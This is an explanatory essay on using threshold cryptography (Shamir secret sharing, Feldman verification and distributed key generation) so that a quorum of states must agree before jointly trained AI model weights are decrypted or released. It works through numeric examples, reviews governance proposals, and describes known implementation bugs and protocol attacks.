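# Threshold cryptography and m-of-n quorums for releasing jointly trained model weights

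## Why states would divide the key to a jointly trained model

Threshold cryptography is a set of methods for dividing a cryptographic key among n holders so that any m of them can use it together, but no smaller group can. This is called an m-of-n rule, and a group large enough to satisfy it is a quorum. Each holder keeps a share, a piece of the key that reveals nothing about the key by itself. States that train an AI model together could encrypt it and divide the key among themselves, so that no state could copy, release or deploy the model alone. They would unlock the model only when a quorum agreed.

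### What a copied file gives away

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's outputs are good. To run the model, a computer turns the user's input into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the extra data needed to resume training. Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. A joint project would therefore have many checkpoints to guard.

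Even a model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up only a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. According to the blog essay *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative with an armed escort carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025, because the supercomputer there has no connection to outside networks.

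Anyone who has a model's plaintext weights, meaning weights in readable form, can run it with suitable chips and fairly standard software, and needs far fewer chips than the training took. They can also train the model further, for instance to remove its refusals. Someone who copies the weights avoids the expense of creating the model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimate that a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and project a cost of $6.6 billion for 2028, though they warn that the figures are rough.

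### What partners fear from one another

Much of the writing on securing model weights concerns theft by outsiders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that preventing theft would require unprecedented security. A partner state is better placed to take the weights than any outsider. Its engineers work on the project, its officials have reasons to visit, and its companies may run the machines. Because copying the weights leaves the original in place, the other members may never find out.

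A member could also do things with the model that the others had rejected, such as using it in intelligence operations, selling access to it, or publishing the weights. Publication is the most extreme case because the other members could not undo it once outsiders had downloaded the weights.

Another reason is the location of the computers. Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint project to need only a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states, so at least one member would have its main investment on foreign soil. A data centre's host state has police and soldiers there, and the other members do not. It could seize the building and keep the model for itself, or cut off its partners' access.

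A government can quickly cut off foreign access to a model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that the American company Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government directed the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later reversed the order. The foreign users were customers who owned no part of the model, so the episode is evidence of one government's readiness to cut off foreign access, but only indirect evidence of how it would treat co-owners.

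Encryption with a divided key addresses some of these fears better than others. It protects best against the copying of stored files, because a member cannot use an encrypted checkpoint without a quorum. Every member can therefore safely keep its own encrypted copy at home, so a host that seizes a data centre does not take the only copy of the model. The other members would still lose access to the seized machines, however, and would need chips of their own to run the model.

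### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a related problem with the nuclear weapons it kept on allied territory during the Cold War. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, quotes a report to President Kennedy that American inspectors in Germany and Turkey had seen aircraft ready for take-off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of US control they reported was a lone 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. Kennedy ordered technical measures to put some 7,000 weapons dispersed to NATO commands under American control. This led to a series of code locks, later known as permissive action links, which meant that possessing a weapon was no longer enough to use it. Development began in about 1961, but deployment was slow, and twenty years later about half of the US warheads in Europe still had four-digit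 code locks.

An encrypted checkpoint in a foreign data centre partly resembles a locked warhead on a foreign runway. But a warhead is a single object, so its owners would notice if it went missing, and designers could fit it with mechanisms that wreck it if a thief tampers with it. Weights have no comparable protection once someone has decrypted them, because a thief can then take any number of copies without leaving a trace.

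Code locks of this kind served one national authority. According to Anderson, American planners feared from the late 1970s that a Soviet strike might kill the president and all lawful successors, leaving the arsenal intact but useless. They therefore wanted shared control, so that combinations of officers could jointly arm weapons in an emergency. The mathematics for this is secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979.

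Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, extended the idea to rival states. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, written for a 1988 conference, Simmons (1990) described a hypothetical treaty under which a controlled action needs the agreement of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American one, so that extra Russians cannot stand in for missing Americans. His reasoning applies directly to model weights. He argued that in most real systems nobody can identify a person or device that deserves unconditional trust, so the remaining way to gain confidence is to require several parties to agree.

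Anderson also warns about relying on multiple checks. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours after crews loaded live warheads onto an aircraft by mistake. Handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and the navigator all missed chances to catch the error. People tend to check less carefully when they know that others will check too. If officials in nine governments received the same request to unlock a model, each might assume that another government had read the safety report.

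### Four cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a file. It is fast enough for files of many terabytes, and the key is typically only 256 bits (32 bytes). Its weakness for a joint project is that, as Simmons noted, two parties who share such a key must trust each other completely, since either can do anything the other can.

Public-key encryption uses a public key, which anyone may have, to encrypt data and a linked private key to decrypt it. A training cluster with only the public key could therefore encrypt each new checkpoint without being able to decrypt it afterwards. The states would then have to trust whoever holds the private key. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) considers the same problem for industrial plants that want to add up confidential figures. One trusted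 party can keep the private key, which is simple but lets that party decrypt the total alone. Alternatively, the plants can divide the decryption capability so that a set number of them must each contribute a partial decryption, but this requires more communication and a more complicated set-up.

A joint AI project would normally combine symmetric and public-key encryption. It would encrypt each checkpoint with a separate symmetric key, called the data key, and then encrypt the data key with the project's public key. The member states would divide the matching private key, called the project key here. A quorum then has to process only a few dozen bytes to unlock a file of any size.

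A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits long regardless of the file's size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and there is no practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. States can therefore use a hash to identify one exact checkpoint in an agreement without opening the file.

The holder of a private key can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the message came from that holder and that nobody has altered it since. Signing does not conceal the message. Anderson describes an early use between adversaries, in which seismic sensors monitoring a nuclear test ban would sign their readings inside the monitored state's territory. A government might disown an awkward reading by claiming that a defector had leaked the key, so the design had each sensor generate its own key after both sides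 had sealed the package.

### Decrypting the weights and authorising their use

A quorum can control two separate acts. The first is decrypting the weights, which turns a stored file into a model that a computer can run. The second is authorising a particular deployment of that model under set terms.

Suppose the members agree to let one country's health service use the model for a year. Once enough members apply their shares to decrypt the weights, the plaintext weights are on some set of machines and the divided key no longer protects them. Whoever operates those machines might keep a copy or also run the model for the defence ministry. To limit this, the members could jointly sign a statement that gives the hash of the checkpoint, the permitted machines, the purpose and an expiry date. Machines designed to check for such a signature would run the model only within the statement's terms,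 and the permission would lapse unless a quorum renewed it.

Neither form of control is enough alone, because a signature requirement doesn't stop someone from running a plaintext copy on ordinary hardware that checks nothing, and decryption control doesn't restrict what happens once the file is decrypted. A project may also want different quorums for publishing the weights and for authorizing a one-year deployment, since only publication is irreversible.

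### Proposals for joint projects

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out the fullest political design with a divided key. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The note models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a shared satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the semiconductor supply chain.

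The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. It could make most decisions alone, because they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, including releasing weights and deploying models, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. A state this dominant might ignore a vote it had lost, so the note proposes two safeguards. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founders, so that two thirds of them (six of nine) would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

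Dividing the key gives the other founders a veto that does not depend on American goodwill, while the United States gets the larger vote and the larger share of the machines. The proposal gives little technical detail. A footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing "or a similar method", and the word "parts" leaves it unclear whether each founder would hold a share of the key or a piece of the encrypted file.

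The voting and decryption rules are also inconsistent, because votes are weighted by investment while decryption counts each founder equally. Six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, although the United States could block the decision to do so with its 52% of the votes. The draft treaty in the note's appendix does not mention keys. It also omits the founders' separate consent, and major decisions need only two thirds of the votes. The United States could in principle reach that threshold with the support of later investors, even if every other founder objected. A government that signed the draft would therefore lack the protection described in the body of the note.

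The note describes work in progress from a line of research with no current plan to continue, and says many of its specifics are probably wrong. It also expresses more hesitation than before about whether an international AGI project is desirable, because a software-driven explosion in AI capability now seems more likely to be muted and ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to make AI systems do what people intend. Neither reason affects whether a divided key would work. Another footnote acknowledges that the United States might refuse the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

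*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, protected by isolation from outside networks, vetted staff, "specialized encrypted hardware" and a neutral location. The main text does not specify who would control the encryption keys. A neutral location makes seizure by a rival member less likely, but the host government could still seize the model.

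The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, also does not specify how keys would be controlled. It is meant for countries with mid-sized economies that are worried about depending on American or Chinese systems, and it leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Its nearest equivalent to a safeguard is the political difficulty of getting members with differing interests to agree to withhold the technology. That is plausible for decisions the members make together, but it does little to stop a host from acting alone.

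In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that a US-led partnership could transfer jointly trained weights to licensed entities in each member state. Under this approach, which is the opposite of dividing the key, no member could be cut off, but none would have a technical veto over the others. A government's choice between the two designs depends on whether it worries more about its partners excluding it or about them misusing the model.

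Proposals for joint projects often leave open how the project would make decisions. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketches a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and lists decision-making among the details still to settle. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, proposes a coalition of middle powers and expects the United States to press its members through trade and security cooperation. Under a threshold rule, an outside power could use such pressure to block a decryption by winning over only enough holders to deny the others a quorum.

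None of these projects exists yet. In August 2026 an Uppsala University (2026) article on the blueprint still said the partnership "could begin" with a small group of countries. Brief news searches in early December 2026 found no government that has adopted divided keys for model weights. Recent joint statements by governments concern oversight. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November the Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

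## Splitting a key with Shamir's secret sharing

Cutting a key into pieces, the obvious way to divide it, protects it badly. If four states each held 8 bytes of a 32-byte key, any three together could find the missing 8 bytes by trying every possibility, a search within reach of a government's computers. If two states lost their pieces, nobody could recover the key.

Padlocks can enforce an exact threshold, but the number of locks grows quickly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys, because every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Under the six-of-nine rule that Forethought proposes for decrypting weights, the founders would need 126 locks and 56 keys each, whereas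 Shamir's scheme would give each of them a single number.

### Points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the slope open. Three points determine a parabola, and two do not. In general, m points determine a polynomial of degree m−1 (a formula whose highest power of x is m−1), and fewer points leave it open. Shamir hides the secret in such a polynomial. The dealer, the party that creates the key and hands out the shares, works as follows:

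1. Choose a prime number p larger than both the secret and the number of holders, and announce it.
2. Pick m−1 random numbers from 0 to p−1 and use them as the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on in f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + …, where s is the secret.
3. Privately give holder 1 the value f(1), holder 2 the value f(2), and so on, then erase the polynomial.

The secret is f(0), the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Any m holders can pool their points to work out the curve and read off that height. In Blakley's geometric version, from the same year, each share is a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions), any m of the planes meet at one point, and one coordinate of that point is the secret.

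All the arithmetic is modulo p, meaning that only the remainder after division by p counts. The numbers from 0 to p−1 then form a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. Ordinary whole numbers would leak information. Holder 2's share would be the secret plus an even number (2a₁ + 4a₂ and so on), so this holder would know whether the secret was odd or even. Taking remainders modulo an odd prime prevents this leak.

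### A 3-of-5 example

Let the secret be 42, the prime 97, and the rule 3-of-5. The dealer needs a polynomial of degree two and draws the random coefficients 17 and 5, so f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². The dealer evaluates f at 1 through 5 modulo 97 and gives the five holders the shares (1, 64), (2, 96), (3, 41), (4, 93) and (5, 58). For holder 3, for example, the sum is 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which is 41 modulo 97.

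Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 want to recover the secret. They can use Lagrange interpolation, a standard method of fitting a polynomial to points, which multiplies each share by a coefficient and adds up the results. Holder i's coefficient is the product of j/(j−i) over every other participant j. For holder 1, that is 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/8.

A fraction such as 15/8 has to become a whole number modulo 97. Dividing by 8 means multiplying by the number that gives 1 modulo 97 when multiplied by 8. That number is 85, because 8 × 85 = 680 = 7 × 97 + 1. So 15/8 becomes 15 × 85 = 1,275, which is 14 modulo 97. Dividing by 4 likewise means multiplying by 73, so −5/4 becomes −5 × 73 = −365, which is 23 modulo 97.

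| Holder | Share | Weight as a fraction | Weight modulo 97 | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 15/8 | 14 | 896 |
| 3 | 41 | −5/4 | 23 | 943 |
| 5 | 58 | 3/8 | 61 | 3,538 |

The products add up to 5,377. Since 55 × 97 = 5,335, the remainder is 42, which is the secret. Any other three holders would get the same answer using different weights. The secret can still be recovered if any two shares are lost, and a thief who steals any two learns nothing about it.

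### Why two shares reveal nothing

If holders 1 and 3 conspire, they know that the curve passes through (1, 64) and (3, 41), but they cannot tell from these points whether the secret is 42. The polynomial 42 + 17x + 5x² fits both points modulo 97, but so does 43 + 48x + 70x², which would make the secret 43. For a secret of 0, the polynomial is 73x + 88x².

The same holds for every candidate from 0 to 96. A guess at the secret supplies a third point, (0, s), and three points determine exactly one polynomial of degree two or less. So for each of the 97 possible secrets, one pair of coefficients fits the two shares. The dealer chose the pair at random from 97 × 97 = 9,409 equally likely pairs, so whatever the secret is, the chance that these two holders would see the shares 64 and 41 is 1 in 9,409. Their shares give them no reason to favour one secret over another, so if all keys were equally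 likely at the start, as they should be, they still are. The argument works for any threshold m, because m−1 shares plus a guess always determine one polynomial of degree m−1 or less.

No computer, including a quantum computer, can get around this, because the two shares don't determine the secret. A machine that tried all 97 possible secrets would find that every one fits the shares. Faster machines help when the data determine the answer but finding it takes a lot of computation.

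However, the guarantee covers only the shares. A project also publishes a public key and stores encrypted checkpoints, which someone with enough computing power could attack instead. For example, a large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, without any shares, if the project uses elliptic-curve keys, which are common today.

### Sharing the key rather than the weights

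In principle, a project could skip encryption and apply Shamir's scheme directly to the weights, since a file is a long series of numbers. The weights would then be perfectly secret from any group below the threshold, but each share would be as large as the original file. Dividing a 2-terabyte checkpoint among nine states would produce nine 2-terabyte shares. As *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) recounts, Karnin and colleagues proved that perfect secrecy requires each share to be at least as large as the secret. This is because m−1 shares must be consistent with every possible file, so the last share has to carry enough information to single out the right one.

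Under a six-of-nine rule, the dealer would also need 10 terabytes of random numbers for the five random coefficients, and six states would have to bring together 12 terabytes of secret data for every release. They would have to repeat the process for each new checkpoint. An elliptic-curve private key is typically 32 bytes long, so nine shares of it total 288 bytes. The key needs to be split only once for all the checkpoints that the project encrypts under the matching public key.

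Nine states that each keep a full encrypted copy also store 18 terabytes in total, so total storage isn't the deciding factor. But any one of those copies is enough, and the states can make as many or as few as they like.

*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) describes a middle course. The method encrypts the file with a random key and splits the key with Shamir's scheme. An erasure code then adds redundancy and breaks the encrypted file into n fragments, any m of which can rebuild it. Each holder receives one fragment and one key share.

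The fragments can be small because they don't need to conceal anything. Shamir's scheme puts the secret in one coefficient of a polynomial and random numbers in the others. In a simple erasure code, every coefficient holds part of the file, so each fragment is 1/m of the file's size. For a 2-terabyte checkpoint under a six-of-nine rule, each state would store about 333 gigabytes, and all nine together would store 3 terabytes. In Krawczyk's example, five servers hold a confidential database under a 3-of-5 rule. His method needs 66% more storage than a single copy, while direct sharing needs 400% more.

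The drawback is that secrecy now depends on the cipher. Krawczyk did not regard this as a practical limitation, since users of theoretically perfect schemes usually encrypt the shares for delivery and so depend on a cipher anyway. For a joint AI project, saving 15 terabytes hardly matters compared with the cost of training. A better reason to use fragments is that no state would hold the complete encrypted file, so a member that later obtained the key improperly would still have to get fragments from five others. But a state with only a fragment could not back up the whole model.

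Krawczyk also gave a version that rebuilds the file correctly even if some holders return altered pieces. In *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, Bellare and Rogaway (2007) showed that this version can be insecure with some encryption schemes but is secure with the ones people use in practice.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

Shamir's secrecy proof assumes that the dealer and the holders follow the rules, but states that split a key because they distrust one another have little reason to assume that.

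If holder 5 in the earlier example with holders 1, 3 and 5 submits 59 instead of 58, the result rises by holder 5's weight of 61, from 42 to 103, which is 6 modulo 97. The others now have the wrong key, but holder 5 knows it added 1 to its share and can subtract 61 to get the true secret. One dishonest state could therefore obtain the key while denying it to its partners. They would notice the failure when the checkpoint did not decrypt, but would not know who had caused it. If more than m states had submitted shares, they could test different combinations of m shares until one worked. Nine states under a six-of-nine rule have only 84 combinations to test, though the method still needs six honest shares.

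A dishonest dealer is harder to detect. Suppose the dealer gives holder 4 the value 90 instead of 93. Holders 1, 3 and 5 still recover 42, but holders 1, 2 and 4 get 41. Nobody finds out until a group that includes holder 4 tries to use the key, perhaps years later in an emergency. Under a six-of-nine rule, if a dealer gave worthless shares to three states, all six of the others would have to take part to recover the key, so each of them would have a veto that the treaty did not grant.

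*A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) solved both problems with a share that "proves its own validity". Earlier methods required the dealer and the holders to exchange questions and answers. In Feldman's method, the dealer publishes some extra numbers once, which each holder uses to check its own share.

The dealer publishes each coefficient in disguised form. It takes a public number g and raises it to the power of the coefficient, modulo a second prime. If the numbers are large enough, an ordinary computer can calculate the power easily but cannot work backwards to the exponent, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. Write C₀ for g to the power of the secret, and C₁, C₂ and so on for g to the power of the other coefficients. Holder j, whose share is sⱼ, checks that

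g^(sⱼ) = C₀ × C₁^j × C₂^(j²) × …

The equation holds for a correct share because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents. The right-hand side is therefore g^(s + a₁j + a₂j² + …), which equals g^(f(j)).

The example can use g = 16 and a second prime of 389, because the powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps. The dealer publishes C₀ = 16⁴² = 25, C₁ = 16¹⁷ = 370 and C₂ = 16⁵ = 221, all modulo 389. Holder 3 has the share 41 and computes 16⁴¹ = 269. It then computes 25 × 370³ × 221⁹, which is also 269, so the share is good. If the dealer had sent 40, holder 3 would have computed 16⁴⁰ = 187, which does not match. The other holders can run the same check on any share that holder 3 submits later, so they can detect a false share and identify the state that submitted it.

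The check is useful only if everyone sees the same published numbers. Otherwise a dealer could give two groups of states shares from different polynomials, each consistent with the numbers that group saw. In *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, Chen and Lindell have the holders send one another the numbers they received and stop if any differ. The classic version guarantees that honest holders get their shares, but it assumes that most holders are honest. Chen and Lindell drop that assumption, so their version protects a state even if most of its partners collude, but any participant can halt the procedure. This seems a good tradeoff for a group of governments, since they can start again after a failure and ask who caused it.

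Publishing C₀ reveals something about the secret, because anyone can use it to test a guess. Chen and Lindell point out that this is harmless when the secret is an elliptic-curve private key, although cryptographers often call it a flaw in Feldman's method. C₀ is then the public key, which the project publishes anyway. (Elliptic-curve systems replace powers of g with multiples of a point on a curve, but the check has the same form.) Publishing C₀ would matter if a project chose a different type of key to resist quantum computers, because a quantum computer could calculate the secret from C₀ alone. Such a project could use newer, hash-based forms of verifiable sharing.

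### Errors in real software

Shamir's scheme takes only a few dozen lines of code, but programmers have repeatedly implemented it incorrectly. Most documented cases come from software that protects cryptocurrency, where someone who finds a flaw can profit from it.

The secret is f(0), so anyone who receives the share for x = 0 has the whole secret. *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes software that let participants choose their own identification numbers and rejected 0 but not the modulus, which is equivalent to 0 in modular arithmetic. In the example above, a holder who registered as number 97 would receive f(97) = f(0) = 42. Trail of Bits found the flaw in a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and in five other projects. A related bug let an attacker crash other participants' machines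 by choosing a number equal to theirs modulo the prime, which forced a division by zero. Five of the six projects had fixed their code by 20 December 2021, two months after the discovery. A project with nine members can avoid both bugs by permanently numbering them 1 to 9.

Poor randomness can lower the threshold without any visible sign. The HTC Exodus 1, a smartphone with a built-in cryptocurrency wallet, let its owner divide a recovery key among five trusted contacts, any three of whom could restore the wallet. The phone encrypted the wallet's master secret, sent the encrypted copy to all five, and divided only the encryption key, much as a joint AI project would. *HTC EXODUS 1. Funds are SSSafu* (Bédrune, 2019) showed that the phone's random number generator returned the same bytes each time the software called it, so the supposedly random coefficients depended on the key itself. Two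 contacts could combine their shares into a system of equations with at most 256 solutions and find the right key in about 0.2 seconds. After an update in February 2019, the phone no longer initialised the generator at all, so every owner got the same encryption key and a single contact could recover the master secret. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, noted that an attacker could do this remotely. HTC had fixed the problems by the end of March 2019.

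Even a slight bias in how the polynomial's coefficients are chosen is a flaw. Many programs split a key one byte at a time, using a field of 256 elements, so a 32-byte key needs 32 polynomials. Each random coefficient should be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 255. GitLab's *Sharks has a Bias of Polynomial Coefficients in Secret Sharing* (2024) describes a library that never chose 0. Under a 2-of-n rule, the polynomial is then a line that is never flat, so a holder knows that the secret byte differs from their own share, which rules out one of the 256 possible values. If someone splits the same secret repeatedly, each new share can rule out another value. The auditing firm Cure53 estimated that 500 to 1,500 repetitions would reveal the secret under ideal conditions. A project that issued new shares of the same key every month would need more than forty years to reach 500.

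Some programmers introduced this bias deliberately, because a highest coefficient of 0 lowers the polynomial's degree and lets fewer shares recover that byte. MacPherson (2025), in *Allowing zero leading coefficients in our open-source SSS library*, recounts how the wallet company Privy forbade 0 after a Cure53 audit in February 2023. Another firm objected that the restriction broke perfect secrecy, Cure53 reversed its advice in April 2024, and Privy removed the restriction in January 2025. The original risk to the whole key was tiny, since all 32 highest coefficients would be 0 together only once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Specialists took about two years to settle a question about a single coefficient, which suggests that a treaty project should use a widely reviewed library without modifying it.

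Other errors change the threshold. Wiz's *GHSA-978j-88f3-p5j3*, a vulnerability database entry, describes a Rust programming library that set the threshold to three regardless of the number the user requested. If nine states had used it to require six shares, any three states could have recovered the key. A rehearsal with six shares would have succeeded despite the error, so the states would also have had to test whether five shares failed.

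The opposite error can make a key unusable. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) reports an investigation that led to ten vulnerability disclosures in software built on Feldman's method. If the software did not count the disguised coefficients, a dishonest participant could publish more than the rule allowed, raising the polynomial's degree and therefore the threshold. If the new threshold exceeded the number of holders, even all of them together could not use the key. Software can prevent this by checking the number of coefficients each participant publishes.

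### Whoever combines the shares knows the key

The scheme's main weakness is that the holders have to bring m shares together in one place to use the secret, and whoever controls that place then has the whole key. This is true even when the software is correct and every share is valid.

Shamir illustrated the scheme with a company whose executives each carry a magnetic card with one share of the key that signs its cheques. A signing device reads any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir noted that the device contains no secret information and so needs no protection against inspection. This is true while the device is idle, but during signing it contains the entire key, and the executives have to trust that nobody has altered it to keep a copy.

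Six governments that pooled their shares on a computer in one member's data centre would be in the same position. The host would need to save only 32 bytes, and no test could later prove that it had not. If those bytes were the project key, the host could decrypt any past or future checkpoint encrypted under the matching public key without asking the other members. The other states would see no sign of this, because their shares would still work normally. Under plain Shamir sharing, the six-of-nine rule might therefore constrain the host only until the members first used the key, and a dealer has the same power from the start. Cryptographers have developed protocols that need neither a dealer nor a combiner.

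## Creating and using a key that nobody holds

To use a dealer, the states would have to agree on someone they all trust. No member government qualifies, and although a neutral country or a specialist company might, every intelligence service with an interest in the model would then try to bribe, hack or pressure it. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991) observed that in commercial and international uses the lack of a commonly trusted party is "more nearly the norm than the exception", and showed how the participants can share a secret without one.

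### A key made from everyone's contributions

In their protocol, each participant secretly chooses a random number, and the secret is the sum of all the numbers. Even if all but one of the participants conspire, they know nothing about the sum, because the missing number could be anything. At this stage, all participants must cooperate to recover the secret. Each participant then divides its number among partners it trusts to act in its place.

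Ingemarsson and Simmons give the example of a bank vault that any two of three vice-presidents can open. Three states could do the same with a key that is the sum of three numbers, one from each state. State A splits its number into two random numbers that add up to it, then gives one to B and the other to C. States B and C split their numbers in the same way. A and B can later recover the key by adding their own numbers to the two pieces of C's number that they hold. State A alone lacks one piece of B's number and one piece of C's, so every possible key remains equally likely.

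Each state is the dealer only for its own number, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else to create or distribute that number. States can also set different rules for who can stand in for them. State A, for example, could allow any two of its close allies to do so, or any three of its other partners.

The protocol has two weaknesses. Ingemarsson and Simmons acknowledged that a participant could hand out worthless pieces, so that partners would wrongly believe they could recover the secret. The participants also have to enter their numbers into a device that adds them up, such as the vault's lock, and that device then holds the secret.

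### Distributed key generation

For public-key encryption, distributed key generation deals with both weaknesses. It combines the idea of adding up contributions with Shamir's polynomials and Feldman's published checks. Torben Pedersen published the standard design in 1991. Under an m-of-n rule, it works as follows:

1. Each state chooses a random polynomial of degree m−1. The constant term is that state's contribution to the project key.
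2. Each state publishes its coefficients in disguised form, as powers of the public number g, and privately sends every other state the value of its polynomial at that state's number.
3. Each state checks the values it receives against the published numbers. If a value fails, the recipient complains publicly, and the sender has to publish a correct one. The others exclude a sender that cannot.
4. Each state adds up the values it received from the remaining senders, including its own. The total is its share of the project key.
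5. Anyone can multiply the disguised constant terms together to get the project's public key.

This works because the sum of several polynomials is another polynomial of the same degree, so the states end up with points on a curve that none of them has seen.

The five states in the earlier 3-of-5 example, which uses arithmetic modulo 97, can also create their key without a dealer. Suppose they contribute 30, 71, 8, 55 and 72. These add up to 236, or 42 modulo 97, so the project key is 42 as before, though nobody calculates that number at any point. State 3 receives 12, 60, 33 and 45 from the others and calculates 85 from its own polynomial. These add up to 235, or 41 modulo 97, the same share the dealer gave it earlier. The public key is 16⁴² = 25 modulo 389.

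Most practical experience with these protocols comes from elections in which several trustees divide the key that decrypts the votes. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, compares the methods that real voting systems use. In the simplest, each trustee creates a key pair, and the public keys are combined into one. A dozen lines of Python can do this, and an expert can read them during the ceremony, but losing any trustee's key makes the votes unreadable. The threshold version still works if some keys are lost, but trustees have to attend together or come back several times, exchange secret messages over authenticated channels, and rely on much longer code.

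Benaloh and colleagues also found that trustees rarely act independently. They often run identical software on equipment that the organiser supplies, and press the buttons they are told to press. Governments have cryptographers, so each could write its own program from a common specification, which local election trustees can hardly do. Governments would also have to check afterwards that the training cluster uses the public key they generated. A host that secretly substituted its own public key could decrypt every new checkpoint, and the other members' shares would be useless.

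### How a participant can influence the key

Pedersen's version lets a dishonest state influence the public key by choosing whether to drop out. Suppose state 1 in the example wants the public key to be an even number. It sends one partner a wrong value and waits for the complaint. By then every state has published its disguised contribution, so state 1 can calculate that the public key will be 25 with its own contribution and 58 without it. It prefers 58, so it ignores the complaint and lets the others exclude it. If the key with its contribution had been even, it would have answered the complaint correctly and stayed in. Because it can choose between two keys, it gets an even one about three times in four.

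*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and colleagues, 2007) discusses a repair that dates from 1999. Each state first publishes its coefficients in a form that hides them completely, by mixing in a second random polynomial. The states then exchange values, deal with complaints and settle whose contributions count before publishing the numbers that determine the public key. If a state refuses to cooperate at that point, the others use the values they already hold to rebuild its contribution and include it. A state therefore cannot withdraw its contribution after seeing the result, as long as enough honest states remain to rebuild it.

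This kind of bias does not by itself reveal the private key. Gennaro and colleagues showed that Pedersen's simpler protocol is good enough for some purposes, including a common type of threshold signature.

A worse attack gives the cheating state the entire private key. In the simplest version, state 5 waits until the other four have published their disguised contributions, which multiply to 49 modulo 389. It chooses a private key, say 10, whose public key is 16¹⁰ = 216 modulo 389. It then publishes 187 as its contribution, because 49 × 187 is 216 modulo 389. The group accepts 216 as the joint public key, and state 5 alone knows the matching private key. With numbers of realistic size, state 5 would not know the exponent that produces 187, so the others can prevent the attack by requiring each state to prove that it knows the exponent for its own contribution.

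Pedersen's protocol gets this assurance from the private values in step 2. If at least m honest states receive values that fit a sender's published numbers, those values determine the sender's polynomial, so the sender must have known it. With fewer than m honest states, the assurance is lost. Benaloh and colleagues show this with an example in which three trustees must all take part in decryption. Two dishonest trustees fake a transcript that passes all the third trustee's checks, and one of them then knows the whole key.

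The same reasoning applies to Forethought's six-of-nine rule. Pedersen's guarantee for nine states covers thresholds only up to five. If four states colluded, the five honest ones would hold five values from each colluding state, one too few to determine a polynomial of degree five. Four governments could therefore hold the project key from the first day, even though the rule is meant to require six.

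The attack is easy to prevent. The states can commit to their numbers before anyone reveals them, or prove that they know the exponents. ElectionGuard, a voting toolkit, takes the second approach. Belenios, an online voting system, instead has each trustee prove that it knows its final share. Benaloh and colleagues proved that with this addition, encryption is as secure as with an ordinary single-owner key, for any threshold, if the attacker controls a fixed group of fewer than m trustees. An earlier published proof had overlooked the attack, so a treaty should specify the exact protocol and the proof that supports it, rather than just requiring "distributed key generation".

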